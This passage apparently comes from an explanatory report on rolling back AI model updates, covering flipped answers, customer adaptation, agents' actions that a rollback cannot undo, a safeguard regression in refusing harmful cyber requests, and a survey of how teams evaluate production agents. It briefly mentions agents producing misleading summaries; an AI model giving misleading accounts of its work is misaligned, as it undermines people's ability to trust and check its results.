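A rollback reverses every flip. In the 1,000-item example, going back to the baseline restores the 50 answers the update broke but breaks the 80 it fixed. This does much more harm six months after release than on the first day, because by then people have built work on the 80 fixed answers and found ways around the 50 broken ones.

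A new model is harder to roll back once customers and other software have adapted to it. Customers rewrite their prompts to suit the new model, and an adapter trained for its weights generally won't work with the old ones. The new version may have saved notes or files in a form that the old version can't read. If it is an agent, it may also have sent emails and changed records, which a rollback won't undo.

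A rollback can also weaken safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmful cyber requests than GPT-6 Astra, so returning to Sol would bring back that weakness, although Sol is also less capable of carrying out those requests. A team can keep rollback practical for longer by storing data in a form both versions can use, keeping the old prompts, and regularly testing the rollback. It also helps to decide before the release how long to keep the old version ready and which results would justify returning to it.

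### How ordinary teams decide

Most companies that build AI products have neither a safety committee nor a regulator reviewing their updates. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 people who work on AI agents and studied 20 teams through in-depth interviews, across 26 fields. It found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents. About 70% gave instructions to an existing model instead of changing its weights, so much of their systems could change whenever their provider released a new version.

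The study also found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Short runs limit how far mistakes can build up. If each step has an independent 99% chance of success, a run of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, but a run of a hundred succeeds only about 37% of the time. The person who steps in can also stop a bad result in an individual task, even if the team released a worse version.

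Survey respondents named reliability as their biggest development challenge, mainly because it was hard to make agents work correctly and to check that they did. Participation was voluntary, and the results describe how teams evaluate agents, not what scores they require or how often they roll back. A team that relies on people's judgement can notice a stiff tone or a misleading summary that automatic tests don't cover, but it can easily miss a task that used to work unless its reviewers see the same tasks before and after each update.
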